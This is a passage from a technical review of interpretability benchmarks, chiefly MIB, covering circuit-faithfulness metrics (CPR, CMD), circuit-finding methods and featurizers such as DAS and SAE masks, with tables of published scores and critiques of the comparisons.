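Six of the ten sizes are 5% or less, but they add little to the area because the gaps between them are narrow. The part of the plot from 20% to 100% has a width of 0.8, out of a total of 0.999, so if f were constant, circuits with more than 20% of the edges would contribute about 80% of the area.

The circuit with half the edges has a weight of 0.4 in the sum. The circuits with 1% and 2% of the edges, the sizes Hanna and colleagues looked for when they introduced EAP-IG, have a combined weight of less than 0.03. A method could therefore find excellent circuits at these sizes and barely raise its score.

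The full model also counts, with a weight of 0.25, and its f is always 1. A ranking whose circuits have an f of 0 until the last edges are restored would therefore have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75. Random rankings get close to these scores in Mueller and colleagues' results (0.25 to 0.32 on CPR and 0.68 to 0.75 on CMD).

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora and colleagues criticise CPR for giving too much weight to large circuits and for rewarding overshoot. They propose compactness, the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, circuits with more than 20% of the edges account for only 23% of the weight. Once a circuit ranks the right answer above the counterfactual one, a larger margin doesn't raise its score.

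### Measuring the size of a circuit

Some methods select edges, others whole components or single neurons. To compare them, Mueller and colleagues convert every circuit into a weighted number of edges:

|C| = Σ |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|

The sum covers every edge in the circuit. For an edge that starts at component u, N_u is the set of neurons in u's output, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit includes all of u's neurons and as 0.5 if it includes half of them. Including a component means including all its outgoing edges.

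This means that including an early component adds many more edges than including a late one. In GPT-2 Small, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges: 396 to later heads (132 heads with three inputs each), 12 to MLP layers and one to the output. That is 1.3% of the model's 32,491 edges, so a circuit made of this one head would be too big for the four smallest sizes. A head in the last layer has only two outgoing edges.

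Mueller and colleagues therefore run their node-level methods on single neurons, because circuits made of whole components would be empty at several sizes. At the 0.1% size, a circuit can include about 60 of the 768 neurons in a first-layer head's output.

### The 2025 baselines

The table gives the CMD scores on the public test set. Unless marked otherwise, the methods use counterfactual ablation to find circuits, and the final test always uses it. NAP-IG is the neuron-level version of EAP-IG. Information flow routes (IFR) involves no intervention and keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input. Uniform gradient sampling (UGS) uses gradient descent to learn how likely each edge is to belong to the circuit.

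| Task and model | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP, mean ablation | EAP-IG-inputs | EAP-IG-activations | NAP-IG | IFR | UGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Gemma | – | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.75 | – |
| IOI, Llama | – | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.83 | – |
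| Arithmetic, Llama | – | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 | – |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| MCQA, Gemma | – | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.62 | – |
| MCQA, Llama | – | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.48 | – |
| ARC easy, Gemma | – | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.66 | – |
| ARC easy, Llama | – | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.64 | – |
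| ARC hard, Llama | – | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.76 | – |

The arithmetic row averages addition and subtraction.

The empty cells are for methods that took too long to run or needed too much memory. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that took more than a week, which limited exact patching to the two smallest models. UGS ran out of memory on the larger models, even on an 80 GB GPU processing one example at a time, so there is no evidence about either method in Gemma or Llama.

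The CPR scores, also from the public test set, give a different picture.

| Task and model | Exact edge patching | EAP | EAP, mean ablation | EAP-IG-inputs | NAP-IG | IFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 Small | 2.30 | 1.20 | 0.29 | 1.85 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| IOI, Qwen | 1.21 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 1.63 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| IOI, Gemma | – | 1.29 | 0.68 | 3.20 | 1.52 | 0.25 |
| IOI, Llama | – | 0.85 | 0.98 | 2.08 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
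| Arithmetic, Llama | – | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| MCQA, Qwen | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1.16 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| MCQA, Gemma | – | 1.49 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.71 | 0.38 |
| MCQA, Llama | – | 1.00 | 0.13 | 1.05 | 1.87 | 0.52 |
| ARC easy, Gemma | – | 1.08 | 0.26 | 1.53 | 1.53 | 0.34 |
| ARC easy, Llama | – | 0.80 | 0.34 | 1.04 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| ARC hard, Llama | – | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

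### Findings that hold on nearly every pair

On CMD, EAP does better with counterfactual ablation than with mean ablation in every row. The private test set has one exception, easy science questions in Llama, where mean ablation is better by 0.01. On CPR, mean ablation does better in two cases, IOI in Qwen and IOI in Llama.

Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to perform best because MIB also uses it to evaluate circuits. If different ablations define different circuits, as Miller and colleagues argue, a circuit found with mean ablation may still be a good one under mean ablation, which MIB doesn't test.

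Methods that select edges also beat the corresponding neuron-level methods on CMD in every row, usually by a wide margin. Part of this advantage comes from how size is counted, because each neuron adds a share of all its component's outgoing edges, useful or not. On CPR, however, NAP-IG beats EAP-IG-inputs on multiple choice in Gemma and Llama, scoring 1.87 to 1.05 in Llama.

### EAP against EAP-IG

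EAP-IG-inputs has the best average on both scores. On CPR, it beats EAP in all 11 rows of the public set and, with two exceptions, on the private set. Both exceptions are on multiple choice. One may be an error in the published table, because EAP-IG-inputs' score on Gemma falls from 1.64 on the public set to 1.05 on the private set, while no other method's score on that pair changes by more than 0.04.

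EAP-IG-inputs and EAP are much closer on CMD. EAP-IG-inputs does better in four rows, ties in four and does worse in three. Its largest gain is on IOI in Qwen, where it lowers CMD from 0.15 to 0.02. Its largest loss is on multiple choice in Llama, where it scores 0.14 and EAP scores 0.09.

On the public set, the average CMD is 0.075 for EAP and 0.068 for EAP-IG-inputs. Without IOI in Qwen, the averages would be 0.068 for EAP and 0.073 for EAP-IG-inputs, so EAP-IG-inputs' lead depends on that one task-model pair. On the private set, EAP-IG-inputs would keep its lead without that pair, mainly because EAP does worse there on easy science questions in Llama.

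EAP's lead on multiple choice in Llama is also uncertain, because the test sets for that task are small and the lead shrinks from 0.05 on the public set to 0.02 on the private one.

CPR has a wider range than CMD, so one task-model pair can dominate its average. For example, EAP-IG-inputs gets 3.20 for IOI in Gemma but 0.99 for arithmetic in Llama. The leaderboard therefore shows a second summary, which first maps each score to between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function. This turns 3.20 into 0.96 and 0.99 into 0.73.

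### Two clear reversals

Some method rankings in the CPR results reverse by margins much too large to be sampling noise. In Llama, EAP scores 0.85 on IOI and IFR only 0.09, but on arithmetic IFR scores 0.89 and EAP 0.55. The model and the measure are the same in both cases, so the reversal must come from the task.

Changing only the model can also reverse the ranking. On IOI, exact edge patching scores higher than EAP-IG-inputs in GPT-2 Small (2.30 versus 1.85) but lower in Qwen (1.21 versus 1.63). Both reversals recur on the private test set with similar scores.

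These results show that no ranking of circuit methods by CPR holds on every task-model pair, though a ranking by CMD still could. By CMD, EAP beats IFR on both Llama tasks, and exact patching leads by only 0.01 in GPT-2 Small but loses heavily in Qwen (0.49 to 0.02).

The reversal for exact patching is less certain than the other one because Mueller and colleagues ran the method on fewer examples, and it might do better in Qwen with the full set.

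### The 2025 competition

Three teams entered the competition run by Arad and colleagues with a total of eight circuit methods. Each team tried to improve a different part of the search.

Philipp Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods in three ways. Their parallel version averages the edge scores of EAP, EAP-IG-inputs and EAP-IG-activations. Their sequential version uses the scores from EAP-IG-inputs as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. A hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

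Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues recomputed EAP-IG's scores on resampled training data and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. They then filled a fixed share of the circuit with the edges that had the highest positive scores, and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. This is a compromise between the rules that Mueller and colleagues use for CPR and CMD. Finally, they assembled the circuit with integer programming, a standard optimisation technique.

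Nicolò Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges.

The table shows the three pairs that the first two teams both entered.

| Method | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 | CPR: IOI, Qwen | CPR: MCQA, Qwen | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: MCQA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs (baseline) | 1.85 | 1.63 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Parallel combination | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
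| Sequential combination | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Hybrid combination | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

The hybrid has the highest CPR on all three pairs. The CMD scores of the edge-selection entry, which Arad and colleagues describe as especially strong, are strong only on some pairs. Across the nine columns it covers, the entry beats EAP-IG-inputs in three, ties in three and loses in three. Most of the gaps are 0.01. The exception is multiple choice in Llama, where the entry scores 0.45 and EAP-IG-inputs scores 0.14.

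Path scoring did well on IOI in GPT-2 Small (CPR 2.24) but badly in Qwen (0.35). Like exact patching, it scored higher than EAP-IG-inputs in one of these models and lower in the other.

Small leads over the baselines mean little, because the entries' and baselines' scores may come from different data. The organisers scored the entries on the private test set, but the baseline figures they print match those for the public set. On the private set, exact patching has a CPR of 2.39 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. Using that figure would reduce the hybrid's lead over exact patching from 0.13 to 0.04.

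Arad and colleagues conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric. The missing results are another reason for caution, because the hybrid's success comes from three pairs in the two smallest models.

### Better estimates of each component's effect

Work from 2026 tries to improve on EAP in several ways. One is to correct its estimates. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, start from the exact effect of changing an activation a by δ:

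M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

M measures the model's answer, g is the gradient of M, and H is the matrix of M's second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes. Attribution patching uses only the first term, g·δ. Zhang and Wang add the second term, which takes one more backward pass.

Suppose that M(x) = 3x + 2x² + x³ and that patching changes x from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 6. The first-order Taylor term gives 3, and adding the second-order term gives 5. Splitting the change into two equal steps and using both terms in each gives 5.75. In general, using K steps divides the bound on the remaining error by K².

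The ratio of the second term to the first also helps identify unreliable first estimates. In the example, the ratio is 2/3, which is too high to rely on the first estimate. Zhang and Wang propose running attribution patching on every component and correcting the estimate only where the ratio is high.

Earlier corrections were based on the curvature of each neuron's own activation function. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times larger and almost unrelated to the neuron's own (a correlation of 0.04). With five steps, their correction reduced the estimation error in Llama-3.1-8B by up to 82%. They also report that it recovers the relevant heads better on IOI and Greater-Than.

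However, a more accurate estimate doesn't guarantee a better circuit. The correction brings attribution patching closer to exact patching, but on IOI in Qwen, exact patching itself had a much worse CMD than EAP (0.49 against 0.15). Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their correction leaves out some effects of patching several components together.

RelP instead changes the rules for passing the gradient back through parts of the transformer. Zhang and Wang cite it as improving the faithfulness of circuits.

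### Matryoshka attribution: training for the score

Arora and colleagues' method, MAttr, learns the ranking directly. In each training step, it draws a random circuit size k and gives every component a mask value between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the component's own activation to keep and how much of the counterfactual one to mix in. The method computes the mask values by adding the same constant to every learned score and applying a sigmoid. It chooses the constant so that the values add up to k.

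With three components whose scores are 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are as follows.

| Circuit size k | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.29 |

Each value rises with k and the order stays the same, so one set of scores works for all circuit sizes. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores to maximize the logit difference.

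This training closely resembles CPR because it draws all sizes with equal probability, as CPR weights them equally, and rewards a larger logit difference without limit. MAttr's average CPR of 5.6 on the leaderboard shows the effect. The full model adds only 0.25 to that score, so faithfulness at the smaller sizes must average about 7. When Arora and colleagues drew small sizes more often, compactness improved and CPR fell.

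Apart from the leaderboard score, all the MIB results in *Matryoshka Attribution* come from the developers' own runs on public data. They tuned the competing methods themselves, and MAttr had a significantly higher CPR than each one, for both edges and whole components.

### Patching sets of components

*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of backup components. With ordinary patching, the backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 Small score higher than the name movers (0.74 against 0.14). When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also hold later components at their original values, so that these can't compensate, the name movers score higher (1.16 against 0.60).

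JuntaLearner patches whole sets of components and learns which sets damage the answer most. For GPT-2 Small, it starts with sets of 20 heads and works down to single heads. Large sets can include both a component and its backup, and the smaller ones show which members matter. Holding later components fixed helped only in Qwen3-1.7B, and it is off by default for all three models in the main experiments. Most of the method's performance therefore seems to come from patching sets.

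Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with MAttr on all 12 of MIB's task-model pairs, using circuits of whole components. MAttr has the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner does much better on CMD. They report the sum of 1 − CMD over the 12 pairs, which is 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr, so the average CMD is about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for MAttr. Random rankings of edges score about 0.75, so by this measure MAttr's circuits resemble the model less than random ones probably would.

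The comparison is somewhat unfair to MAttr, because it was trained to produce a large logit difference, while Mueller and colleagues build separate circuits for CPR and CMD from each baseline's scores. A version of MAttr trained to match the model's output might do much better on CMD.

JuntaLearner avoids overshoot, but it doesn't win on every measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also use a score that doesn't count faithfulness above 1 and gives small circuits more weight. On MIB, MAttr does better than JuntaLearner on that score too, because its circuits become faithful at smaller sizes.

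The two methods also differ in what they patch during training. MAttr patches everything outside the circuit, as a faithfulness test does, while JuntaLearner patches the circuit itself, which shows whether the behaviour depends on it. JuntaLearner did better when Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit, and still did better when they subtracted the damage to other tasks.

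The evidence for the newer methods comes from different kinds of tests.

| Method | Pairs covered | Who ran the test | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid combination | 3 | Competition organisers | Private |
| Better edge selection | 10 | Competition organisers | Private |
| MAttr, leaderboard score | 12 | Leaderboard organisers | Private |
| MAttr, other MIB results | 12 | Its developers | Public |
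| JuntaLearner against MAttr | 12 | JuntaLearner's developers | Public |

JuntaLearner's developers trained it once per pair and did little tuning on MIB, which limits the risk that they fitted it to the public data. However, they chose its training objective using validation prompts for IOI in GPT-2 Small. One run per pair is not enough to measure how much the scores vary with the random seed, but a gap of 0.68 in average CMD is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

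## MIB: comparing methods that find a concept

MIB's second track tests methods for finding a single concept inside a model, such as the carry in addition. Mueller and colleagues call such a concept a causal variable. Each test compares the model with a hypothesised algorithm that uses the variable.

### One exchange, made twice

The hypothesised algorithm for two-digit addition is the one children learn at school. It adds the ones digits, sets the carry to 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and adds the carry to the tens digits. Mueller and colleagues illustrate the test with 17 + 25 as the original prompt and 30 + 47 as the counterfactual.

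| | Sum of ones digits | Carry | Sum of tens digits and carry | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 + 25 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 42 |
| 30 + 47 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 77 |
| 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47 | 12 | 0 | 3 | 32 |

The last row is the prediction. To test it, researchers make the same exchange in the network:

1. Run the model on 30 + 47 and save the hidden vector at a chosen layer and token.
2. Re-express that vector with the featurizer and pick out the coordinates that the method selected for the carry.
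3. Run the model on 17 + 25 and overwrite the same coordinates with the saved values.
4. Convert the vector back with the inverse featurizer and let the later layers compute the answer.

The exchange succeeds if the model outputs 32, and interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs for which the exchange succeeds. Mueller and colleagues leave out pairs in which the model gets either prompt wrong. This matters for Gemma, which adds correctly only 65% of the time.

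The score therefore depends on the hypothesised algorithm as well as on the task and the model. If a model adds without storing a carry, every method will score badly, and the low scores will be evidence that the model doesn't use the hypothesised algorithm rather than evidence against the methods.

### The five baselines

Mueller and colleagues compare these ways of choosing what to exchange:

- **Full vector:** exchange the whole hidden vector.
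- **Plain mask:** keep the vector's own dimensions and learn which of them to exchange.
- **PCA mask:** re-express the vector by principal component analysis, then learn which components to exchange.
- **SAE mask:** re-express it with a sparse autoencoder, then learn which features to exchange.
- **DAS:** learn new directions for the variable and exchange those.

At each layer, MIB tested a few token positions and kept the best one. It reports the average score over all layers and the score at the best layer. Even a perfect method could average less than 100%, because a model may hold a variable in only some of its layers.

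### Multiple choice: position and letter

For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the original prompt has options A to D and the fourth is right, while the counterfactual has options W to Z and the second is right. Exchanging the position should make the model answer "B", the second letter in the original prompt, while exchanging the letter should make it answer "X". A method that exchanges both variables at once can't pass both tests.

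The table gives the average over layers, with the best layer in brackets, for MCQA.

| Method | Letter, Gemma | Letter, Llama | Letter, Qwen | Position, Gemma | Position, Llama | Position, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 95 (97) | 94 (100) | 86 (95) | 77 (93) | 77 (91) | 78 (100) |
| Plain mask | 84 (99) | 86 (100) | 46 (94) | 63 (84) | 66 (73) | 60 (99) |
| PCA mask | 57 (96) | 65 (99) | 22 (76) | 52 (81) | 53 (74) | 54 (100) |
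| SAE mask | 73 (90) | 80 (99) | – | 51 (65) | 58 (65) | – |
| Full vector | 61 (100) | 77 (100) | 35 (99) | 44 (77) | 46 (68) | 49 (99) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, by at least 8 points. The best-layer scores for the letter are much less informative. The last layer's vector at the last token determines the next token, so exchanging that full vector is guaranteed to work.

Qwen has no SAE score, presumably because Mueller and colleagues used two public collections of SAEs, one for Gemma and one for Llama. This gap could mislead someone who averages the letter scores over the available models. Plain masks do better than SAE masks in both Gemma and Llama, but their average would be lower, at 72% against 76.5%, because it includes Qwen.

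Mueller and colleagues suspect that PCA scores low on MCQA because about 100 examples are too few to compute good components. The easy ARC questions have far more training data, and PCA masks score higher than SAE masks there. For the letter in Gemma, PCA masks score 57% on MCQA and 78% on ARC, while SAE masks score 73% and 70%.

### RAVEL, with a random baseline

In MIB's version of RAVEL, half of the prompts are about the attribute that the method is supposed to change. The answers to the other half should stay the same, so an intervention that does nothing passes about half of the test, as it does in the original benchmark.

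Muratore and Mathis (2026) measured this floor in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* by exchanging as many random directions as DAS uses. The table adds their result to the published averages.

| Method | Continent, Gemma | Country, Gemma | Language, Gemma | Continent, Llama | Country, Llama | Language, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 75 | 57 | 62 | 75 | 58 | 63 |
| Plain mask | 66 | 53 | 54 | 68 | 53 | 58 |
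| PCA mask | 63 | 47 | 50 | 62 | 48 | 53 |
| SAE mask | 64 | 49 | 53 | 64 | 50 | 55 |
| Full vector | 48 | 49 | 45 | 53 | 47 | 47 |
| Random directions | 61 | 50 | 55 | 62 | 51 | 56 |

The floor is probably highest for continents because two cities often share a continent, and then the right answer doesn't change even when the prompt asks for the continent.

SAE masks average 64% on continents, only 2 or 3 points better than the random directions in the last row, and on country and language they average slightly below random. At their best layer, they reach 72% on continents in both models, compared with 62% for random directions. The SAE features seem to hold some information about the continent, but only in some layers. DAS beats random directions by 7 to 14 points on average, so its lead is real but smaller than it looks from the raw percentages.

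The multiple-choice position also has a floor. Random directions score 33% because only the letters differ in a third of the pairs, and for those pairs leaving the answer unchanged is correct.

### IOI needs a different score

For IOI in GPT-2 Small, the two variables are the position of the repeated name and its identity. Exchanging the identity should change only how strongly the model prefers the name it outputs, not which name it outputs. Mueller and colleagues therefore fitted a formula that predicts the logit difference from the two variables. The score is the mean squared error between that prediction and the network's logit difference, so lower is better. They looked for the variables in the four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues had found.

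| Method | Position | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Plain mask | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| PCA mask | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Full vector | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Random directions (Muratore and Mathis) | 5.87 | 3.69 |
| No change (Muratore and Mathis) | 16.19 | 5.39 |

All the trained methods are nearly tied on position. Their order on identity is unsettled. DAS seems to have a clear lead, but when Muratore and Mathis ran it through the benchmark's own evaluation code, they got 2.93, which is worse than the published score for the full vector.

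### Why DAS and SAEs don't compete on equal terms

The track has 20 combinations of variable and model, including the science questions and the carry, and DAS has the best average on 19 of them. Neither circuit score produced nearly as consistent a winner, but DAS also gets the most supervision. The hypothesised algorithm supplies the right answer for every training pair, and DAS learns directions that produce those answers, which is almost exactly what the test measures. SAE training doesn't use those answers; they affect only the mask that selects among the features. Mueller and colleagues therefore treat DAS as a "skyline", a reference for how well unsupervised featurizers might do.

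SAEs are more fairly compared with plain masks, which also select from features that existed before the task did. Plain masks have the higher average on all 16 combinations where Mueller and colleagues tested both. From this they conclude that SAE features are no better than a vector's own dimensions, which agrees with the poor steering results for SAEs in *AxBench*.

Part of the gap may come from how SAE reconstruction error is handled. An SAE doesn't rebuild a hidden vector perfectly, so Mueller and colleagues add back the remainder, always from the original prompt. If the remainder holds part of the variable, no choice of features can swap that part. This could be why SAE masks reach only 90% on the letter at Gemma's best layer, while the full vector reaches 100%.

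### The carry that no method finds

On the carry variable, every method does badly.

| Method | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Plain mask | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| PCA mask | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE mask | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Full vector | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Random directions (Muratore and Mathis) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |

These figures come from the version of *MIB* that Muratore and Mathis could reproduce. Other versions have different numbers for this variable.

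Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma results as chance-level. Even the 54% for DAS in Llama probably doesn't show that DAS found the carry. Half of the test pairs are random, and the other half differ in the carry but have the same ones digit in the answer. In one such pair, the original sum is 17 + 75 = 92 and the counterfactual is 11 + 71 = 82. Removing the carry from the original sum should give 82, but copying the tens digit of the counterfactual answer would also give 82.

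A random pair can show whether a method moves the carry or copies the tens digit. Moving the carry from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 changes the answer from 42 to 32, while copying the tens digit changes it to 72. DAS failed completely when Mueller and colleagues tested it in Llama on random pairs alone. A method that copied only the tens digit would pass nearly all the designed pairs and few of the random ones, so it would score a little over 50% on the mixture.

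They offer three explanations for the poor scores:

- **Tokenisation.** Gemma splits numbers into digits and Llama doesn't, which probably accounts for the difference between the two models, but not for the failure in both.
- **No such variable.** The models may add in some way that never involves a carry.
- **A non-linear representation.** The carry may be there, but in a form that no rotation of the hidden vector can isolate.

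If the second explanation is right, no future method should find the carry in these models, so it can't be used to rank methods. If the third is right, the carry is the best test in the track, because a better featurizer would score higher on it.

The scoring rule also matters. At one layer, Muratore and Mathis's own method scored 46.3% when the model could output any number, but 71.3% when they compared only the sum with the carry and the sum without it. They conclude that the carry does move, but that the model often then writes some other number. But a changed tens digit would also favour the expected sum on the designed pairs, so separate results for the random pairs would be more convincing.

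### Non-linear featurizers in the 2025 competition

Lea Hirlimann and colleagues submitted the two concept-finding methods in the competition that Arad and colleagues ran. Both extend DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through a tanh function, which squashes large values, and the other does the same and adds a small neural network. The table gives average scores in Llama.

| Variable | DAS | With tanh | With tanh and a small network |
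|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| RAVEL, country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| RAVEL, language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| MCQA, letter | 94 | – | 95 |
| MCQA, position | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on RAVEL are large. In Qwen, the only other model entered, the gains on multiple choice were at most 4 points.

But a more flexible featurizer may find a variable the model doesn't have. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that an unrestricted featurizer can perfectly match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it. The proof assumes that different prompts always produce different hidden vectors, that at each layer every possible answer has some hidden vector that leads to it, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

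Roughly speaking, because every prompt has its own hidden vector, the featurizer can act as a lookup table from vectors to values of the variable. After the exchange, the inverse featurizer can turn the new value into a hidden vector that makes the later layers output the expected answer. The researcher then credits the model with a computation that the featurizer performed.

This proves that such a featurizer exists, but it does not guarantee that anyone could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new prompts. Sutter and colleagues therefore also tried learning one on IOI, using Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The variable was whether the first or second of the two names is repeated, and they measured accuracy on prompts not used for training.

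A featurizer made from an invertible neural network reached 100% accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task. It also matched the algorithm to the trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, although neither had learned IOI. When the featurizer was limited to rotations, as in DAS, accuracy in the largest model came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained.

Flexible featurizers don't always succeed. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs for equality, accuracy for one variable, a copy of the first input, stayed at about 50% regardless of the featurizer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of the featurizer they used.

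Arad and colleagues raise the same objection to the competition results and ask for more controls. Two details suggest that the RAVEL gains may be genuine, though neither can replace a control. Adding a small network to the tanh did not improve the score, although extra flexibility should help if the featurizer is creating the variable rather than finding it in the model. The tanh version also did no better than DAS on the carry, where a featurizer that could create the variable might have scored higher. A benchmark could run each featurizer on a copy of the model with random weights and report that score beside the normal one, but it would have to drop the rule that the model must first answer correctly.

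### Training on the model's own answers

Muratore and Mathis use only linear featurizers because of Sutter and colleagues' result, and change the supervision instead. Their method, PSI, needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for the exchange, whereas DAS needs an algorithm that computes the expected answer for each training pair.

For a multiple-choice question, the list is the four option letters, and the rule is that the first prompt should take on the second prompt's position. The training target is the unmodified model's probabilities for the four positions on the second prompt, so nobody has to supply the right answer. This avoids less work for the carry, because listing the two candidate sums requires doing the addition.

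PSI has higher published averages than DAS on several variables, including 97% against 88% for the letter on science questions in Llama. Part of that lead comes from PSI's additional training. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods the same number of training steps on multiple-choice position in Gemma, DAS scored 91.7% and three versions of PSI scored between 89.0% and 92.0%. On RAVEL, PSI trails DAS on all six combinations, by 3 to 11 points.

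They also tested what happens when the model is wrong. They trained PSI on Gemma's own answers to 2,241 science questions, about 80% of which it answers correctly, and trained a second version on the right answers. They exchanged the position between pairs of new questions. In the 111 pairs where Gemma had answered the second question wrongly, the exchange reproduced that wrong answer 85.9% of the time with PSI and 72.1% with the version trained on right answers.

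The version trained on right answers scored slightly higher on MIB (71.5% to 70.0%), but the gap could be due to chance. MIB counts only pairs that the model answers correctly, so its score can't reflect PSI's advantage on the model's mistakes.

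## What the benchmarks trade away

The six benchmarks fix the following tasks, models and methods.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models and sizes | Methods compared | Is the true answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterpBench | 85 short programs and IOI | 86 small purpose-trained transformers | Circuit-finding methods | Yes, by construction |
| CausalGym | 29 on English grammar | Nine Pythia models, 14M to 6.9B | Methods that return a single direction | No |
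| RAVEL | 23 attributes of five types of entity | Llama2-7B | Featurizers | No |
| SAEBench | Eight measures of SAE quality | Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B | SAEs | No |
| AxBench | Detecting and steering 500 concepts per layer | Gemma-2 2B and 9B, instruction-tuned | Any method that can detect or steer, including prompting | Only whether a text contains the concept |
| MIB | IOI, arithmetic, multiple choice, science questions; RAVEL's cities for concepts | GPT-2 Small (117M) to Llama-3.1 8B, and a tiny IOI model | Circuit-finding methods and featurizers | Only in the tiny model |

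None of these models has more than about 9 billion parameters, and the only ones with known circuits are small models that researchers trained for the purpose.

### Every method runs only in small models

Researchers can run even slow methods on small models, so they can score every method on every task. InterpBench runs all five methods in its comparison on all 16 tasks. MIB reports scores for exact patching and UGS only on GPT-2 Small and Qwen.

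The compute a method needs depends on how many passes it makes through the model. Mueller and colleagues explain that EAP needs a fixed number of passes, EAP-IG-inputs needs one for each gradient step, EAP-IG-activations needs one for each step in each layer, and exact patching needs one for each edge. In GPT-2 Small, with the usual five steps, that is about 5 passes for EAP-IG-inputs, 60 for EAP-IG-activations and over 32,000 for exact patching. Larger models have more layers and edges, and each pass takes longer.

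Results from small models can't fill the empty cells, because the ranking of methods can change with model size. In CausalGym, DAS fell from first to third place on selectivity as the models grew. CausalGym could show this because its methods take little enough compute to run at all nine sizes.

### Familiar tasks favour familiar methods

Earlier findings on a task can save a lot of searching. When Mueller and colleagues looked for the position and identity of the repeated name in IOI, they needed to search only the four heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. The best match using whole heads used three for the position and one for the identity. In the other three models, future entrants will have to find the relevant heads first.

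Researchers risk tuning their methods to familiar tasks. MIB includes both well-studied and newer tasks, which allows a rough check for this. The table compares average CMD, where lower is better.

| Tasks | EAP | EAP-IG-inputs | Pairs where EAP-IG-inputs is better / tied / worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI and arithmetic | 0.052 | 0.020 | 3 / 2 / 0 |
| Multiple choice and science | 0.095 | 0.108 | 1 / 2 / 3 |

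EAP-IG-inputs, whose developers tested it on IOI, never does worse than EAP on the familiar tasks but usually does no better on the newer ones. This is only weak evidence that the method was tuned to familiar tasks. Most of its advantage on those tasks comes from IOI in Qwen. The newer tasks also share a multiple-choice format, which could explain the difference instead, and on the CPR metric EAP-IG-inputs beats EAP on both kinds of task.

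### Known circuits are certain but artificial

A known circuit lets researchers test whether a method has found every relevant component, because AUROC against that circuit falls when the method misses edges. Mueller and colleagues say they have no fully automated way to test this in ordinary models. Some researchers ablate the circuit a method has found and check whether the behaviour disappears. However, removing half of the full circuit may be enough to break the behaviour, so this check can't show whether the method missed the other half.

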